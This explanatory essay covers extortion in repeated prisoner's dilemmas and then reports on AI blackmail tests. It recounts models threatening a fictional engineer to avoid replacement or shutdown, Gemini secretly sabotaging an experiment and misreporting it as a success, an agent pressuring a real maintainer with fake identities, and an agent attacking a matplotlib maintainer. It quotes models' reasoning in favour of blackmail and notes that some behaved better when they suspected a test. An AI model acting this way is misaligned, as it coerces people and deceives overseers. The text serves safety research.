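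Extorting others may not be worthwhile without an extra incentive. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), people played 49 rounds against each other. Partners punished extorters at their own expense, but the extorters didn't back down, and extortion was profitable only because of a €10 bonus for finishing ahead. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only their own. In the other games, the attempts just destroyed cooperation.

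### Language models as players

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) put five small language models in the students' place. The models played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of the four programs from the 2014 experiment. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and two were ordinary models trained to follow instructions.

Two of the three reasoning models cooperated less with extorters than with generous programs. The difference was 53 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 33 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The third model, Olmo, cooperated with both about equally. The reasoning models' games against extorters mostly ended near mutual defection, so the extorters gained little.

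Qwen's written reasoning suggests that its refusals came from short-term calculation rather than a firm policy. It often worked out the expected score for a single round, in which defecting always scores more than cooperating. When the researchers added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total, Qwen cooperated more steadily with generous programs. Its cooperation with extorters still collapsed quickly, even though giving in would have earned it more points over 30 rounds.

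The instruction-following models were easier to exploit. Llama-3.1-8B cooperated more often with extorters than with generous programs, and was more likely to cooperate just after its opponent had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. A threatener that could tell Llama from Qwen could target the one that is easier to exploit.

These five models are a poor guide to language models in general. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered models in a tournament against 240 well-known strategies and found that they retaliated, forgave, and adapted quickly when an opponent changed its strategy. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also found that cooperation differs between companies' models and between generations of models.

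An extorter that learns can take more from its victims than a fixed program can. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both copies learned only to raise their own scores, they ended up defecting and scored 1 each a round. The researchers then let one copy, the shaper, learn across several games how its opponent changed from one game to the next. The shaper ended up scoring 3.96 a round and its opponent 0.10.

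The opponent would have got more by always defecting. The shaper drew it into cooperating while gradually cooperating less itself, and the opponent's own learning rule didn't correct this. Starting out less cooperative hardly helped, since an opponent that initially cooperated about a quarter of the time finished with 0.07. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only this one model, which could only choose moves, so the result may not carry over to larger models or to people. But it illustrates how a target that keeps adjusting to a more far-sighted player can end up worse off than one that ignores that player.

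### Small stakes and fixed programs

The students in Kiel and Hamburg had very little to lose. A student who always defected against the strong extorter would have earned about €5.50 less over the whole game than one who always cooperated, and she could afford to give that up on principle. She would still have earned ten cents a round, so the program could at worst withhold a benefit. An engineer who refuses a superintelligence might lose her savings or her life. Many people who would turn down an unfair split of a few euros would presumably give in to such a threat.

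Nobody in these games announced a demand. Hilbe and colleagues observe that no single choice reveals an extorter, because it looks like an ordinary player who cooperates a little less than it should. Some people might have refused more firmly if told outright that the program would always take three times their surplus. Others might have given in sooner, because they would have known what cooperating was worth.

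The fixed programs also treated everyone alike. Suppose that two-thirds of people always cooperate, even with an extorter, and the rest cooperate only with a fair partner. The threefold extorter would then average 2.82 a round, and a fair program would average 3. A program that could tell the two groups apart would average 3.48 by extorting the first and playing fair with the second. A superintelligence could do this far better than the programs in these experiments, so their modest earnings are weak evidence of how much it could extract.

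But, as with the engineers ordered back to work, making exceptions for people who hold out encourages others to hold out too. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) studies "unbending" strategies that exploit this weakness. A player who won't yield can teach an adaptive extorter to play fair. Many of the students refused to yield even though they couldn't influence their programs in this way.

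## Language models that blackmailed in tests

The extortionate programs exploited students because researchers had written them to. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that language models, including its own, would blackmail a fictional person without anyone telling them to. This seems to be direct evidence that an AI can have a reason to blackmail people, though its strength depends on why the models did it.

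### The affair and the replacement

Anthropic first described the behaviour in May 2025 in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4, a document covering the model's abilities and safety test results. Testers placed the model in a fictional company and let it read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

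Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that its replacement shared its values and was more capable. It did so more often when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. According to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, Anthropic also found that the model blackmailed more often than earlier models.

In June 2025, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, the model had a goal such as serving American interests, but the company's new leaders had other priorities. An executive called Kyle Johnson was about to wipe the model, and his emails revealed an affair. VentureBeat reports that when leading models faced both shutdown and a conflict over goals, they blackmailed him in 65% to 96% of runs, with Claude Opus 4 at 96%. The Next Web (2026) reports rates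 of 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

Fairly small changes to the set-up could greatly change how often models blackmailed. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reran the test on GPT-4.1, which blackmailed in 65% of runs when the secret was an affair and 36% when it was bribery. Giving the model the role of a "principal" in its instructions cut the rate to 11% in the affair version, and the combined role of "principal" and "mother" cut it to 8% in the bribery version.

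For the June study, Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This suggests that tests can understate how often a model would blackmail a real person. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so other differences between the runs might explain part of the gap.

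### Had the testers left the models any choice?

Critics could object that the tests left a model no other way to keep pursuing its goal. Anthropic's researchers largely agreed, saying that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (Fortune, 2025). They added that real deployments usually offer more options, so a model would be more likely to raise its concerns with users or find some other solution. But they argued that finding the same behaviour in different companies' models pointed to a more fundamental risk than a quirk of one company's training.

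The objection is a good reason not to treat the 96% rate as a forecast of how often deployed models would blackmail people. But it doesn't fully excuse the blackmail, because the models could always have accepted the shutdown.

Closing off the alternatives also gave the models an unusually strong reason to make a threat. A threatener normally loses something if the target refuses, but a model that is about to be wiped, and whose only goal is one it can't pursue afterwards, may lose nothing. If it has no better option, even a 1% chance that Kyle will give in is reason enough to threaten him. The model therefore has little need to predict what he will do, and a reputation for refusing blackmail would protect him only if it made the model practically certain that he would refuse.

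A model with an alternative to blackmail would have to compare the two. If a polite appeal to Kyle's superiors had a 5% chance of stopping the wipe, and blackmail had a 4% chance and would make the appeal fail, the model should send the appeal.

This doesn't explain the 84% result in the earlier test, where the replacement shared the model's values and was better at acting on them. Accepting replacement would probably have served the model's goals better than threatening the engineer to prevent it, unless the model disbelieved the emails or valued its own survival for its own sake.

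### What the models wrote before making threats

Many of the models wrote out their reasoning before acting. The legal research organisation LawAI quotes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote that it had to act instantly to persuade Kyle to postpone or stop the wipe, and that using sensitive information about him was the best strategic move. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model with the goal of serving American interests, which wrote that using the affair as leverage would be the most effective approach and acknowledged that this could count as blackmail.

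Calling blackmail the most effective approach implies that it has some chance of working. But neither passage includes an estimate of how likely Kyle was to give in, or any discussion of what the model should do if he refused. These are short excerpts, and the models may have reasoned more carefully in other runs. Their written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what caused their choices.

The threat had another weakness that these passages don't mention, because the model couldn't send anything to anyone once Kyle had wiped it. In one transcript, a model notes that it has no access to technical systems beyond email. Unless it had arranged for somebody else to reveal the affair, Kyle's best response might have been to wipe it immediately.

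Kutasov and colleagues report no version of the test that varied how likely Kyle was to give in, and the reports of the two outside reruns from 2026 don't describe one either. It would be easy to write a version in which the emails reveal that Kyle had already told his wife and employer about the affair, or that he had no power to stop the wipe. Threatening him would then be useless. If the models still threatened him just as often, their blackmail couldn't depend on an expectation that he would comply.

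The closest existing evidence is that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much less often when it said the scenario was a test than when it said the scenario was real. A fictional Kyle can't stop a real shutdown, so a model that wanted to survive would gain nothing by threatening him. The difference therefore fits an agent that makes threats only when they might work, but it fits equally well with a model that behaves better when it thinks somebody is checking.

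LawAI thinks the models' behaviour is best understood in terms of the threat of replacement and the incentives it creates for an agent pursuing a goal, though it doesn't claim that the models have real intentions or experiences. The Next Web describes a simpler possibility, that the models recognised the start of a familiar story about a cornered AI and continued it. The effect of the assigned roles gives the second view some support, since calling GPT-4.1 a "principal" didn't change Kyle's secret or the likelihood that he would give in. But the role may have changed what the model was trying to achieve, so this doesn't rule out the first view.

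Nobody has shown that these models are expected-utility maximisers. The experiments show that an AI can blackmail someone without a sound instrumental reason, but not that a superintelligence would have such a reason. Even if it had none, an AI that made threats out of habit could still blackmail people.

### Why Anthropic thinks it happened

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the Claude 4 models' behaviour. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong things. Training meant to make the models more capable might have had bad side effects. Or the safety training might have left gaps, so in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned from their original training text. The researchers think the third explanation is largely right.

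At the time, nearly all of this safety training consisted of conversations with a user. It didn't cover situations in which the model could act by itself, for instance by sending emails. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story would. It had probably learned those expectations from science fiction, much of which portrays AIs as hostile.

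In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that its safety training had less influence when it was playing a character other than Claude. The model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

The researchers also trained a model on invented stories in which AIs behaved well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the model's rate of harmful behaviour fell significantly. A larger collection of stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Stories about good AIs might reduce blackmail whatever its cause, so these results don't prove that stories about hostile AIs caused it. The effect of the name is more direct evidence that the models were partly playing a role.

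Training Claude Sonnet 4 to avoid the harmful act in similar scenarios helped surprisingly little. The following rates are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that avoid the harm | 30 million tokens | 15% |
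| Similar scenarios, with responses that also discuss values and ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The training in the bottom row looked quite unlike the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. It worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised its answers to fit Anthropic's principles.

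The model with this training also reasoned differently about Kyle. In the transcript that Kutasov and colleagues quote, it considers blackmail and four other options, including raising legitimate concerns with management, and decides to accept the shutdown. It writes that blackmail would violate Kyle's privacy and set a precedent for AIs to act unethically when somebody threatens their existence. It doesn't mention that Kyle might refuse its demand. A model that rejects blackmail for these reasons would spare both people who would give in and people who wouldn't, which protects people better than any policy of refusing could.

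### Perfect scores and new scenarios

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, meaning that it never blackmailed anyone. This is a large improvement on a blackmail rate of 96%, but some of the scores are weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, because Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test. After this training, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations less like those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had the training.

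Newer models may also know about the test, because many articles about it are online. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues did most of their experiments on models whose original training came before the 2025 study. They warn that a score of 0% on their current tests doesn't guarantee safety in every situation.

GPT-4.1, an older model, still blackmailed often in the rerun that assigned it roles, but another outside team had trouble getting any clear blackmail from the models it tested. That team's paper, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), tests a way of prompting models to reason about ethics. The team reran the blackmail scenario and another about leaking confidential files to a competitor. Models from several companies clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, some answers ran out of space before the model had finished deliberating, mostly under the new prompting method.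 The team interprets these as refusals cut short. Before starting, the researchers had decided that if no model did any harm under ordinary prompting, the test couldn't show whether their method helped. They concluded that testing it would require harder, less widely known scenarios.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for other harmful behaviour. In one scenario, an AI company's research team planned to remove the parts of a model associated with introspection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as the team's research agent, had objected twice, and the project leader had restricted where it could post. Gemini wrote that cancelling the experiment openly would alert the team, who would probably restart it. It then secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported it as a success. It admitted what it had done only after the project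 leader asked detailed questions.

Unlike the quoted blackmail runs, this one includes a prediction of how people would respond. Gemini expected the team to overrule open resistance, so it deceived them. An AI may therefore deceive people who are known to stand firm instead of pressuring them.

Gemini interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. With only 20 runs per model, this isn't strong evidence that those ten wouldn't, because a model that interferes secretly in one run in ten has about a 12% chance of never doing so in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues also adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models, especially Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5, so they advise against using the results to rank models. Gemini wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test, but its secret sabotage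 was only slightly more common in those runs than in the rest.

### Agents that pressed real people

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents had targeted real people during one of its evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

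In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* gives the same account. AISI found no evidence that anyone had come to harm.

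AISI describes this as deception and pressure, and doesn't report that the agent threatened to harm the maintainer, so it wasn't blackmail in the sense used here. The maintainer's refusal kept the malicious code out of the project but didn't make the agent give up, which shows that refusing may achieve little against an agent that can return under a new identity. New identities would be less useful for making threats, because an unknown person has no record of carrying them out.

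The agent was trying to complete its task, and nobody had told it to deceive people. In some runs, badly written instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI doesn't yet know when the agent realised it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed the situation was fictional.

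Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and went beyond the limits in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs. These weren't all independent decisions, because one agent left messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

In February 2026, outside any test, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting tool. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. He had also set the task aside to help beginners learn. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Willison (2026) described the incident at the time, and Lynch and colleagues call the post an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his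 decision.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it went online. The agent's instructions included "Don't stand down", but also a rule against being an asshole. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

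If the agent did act alone, it punished Shambaugh for refusing without first making a threat, so he had no chance to avoid the attack by giving way. The agent may still have aimed to make him reconsider.

The agent gained nothing from Shambaugh. He and the other maintainers later decided that the proposed improvement wasn't worth making, so Shambaugh says they wouldn't have accepted the code anyway. A good predictor might have foreseen this and left him alone, unless it was trying to frighten other maintainers. But the post did influence some onlookers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.
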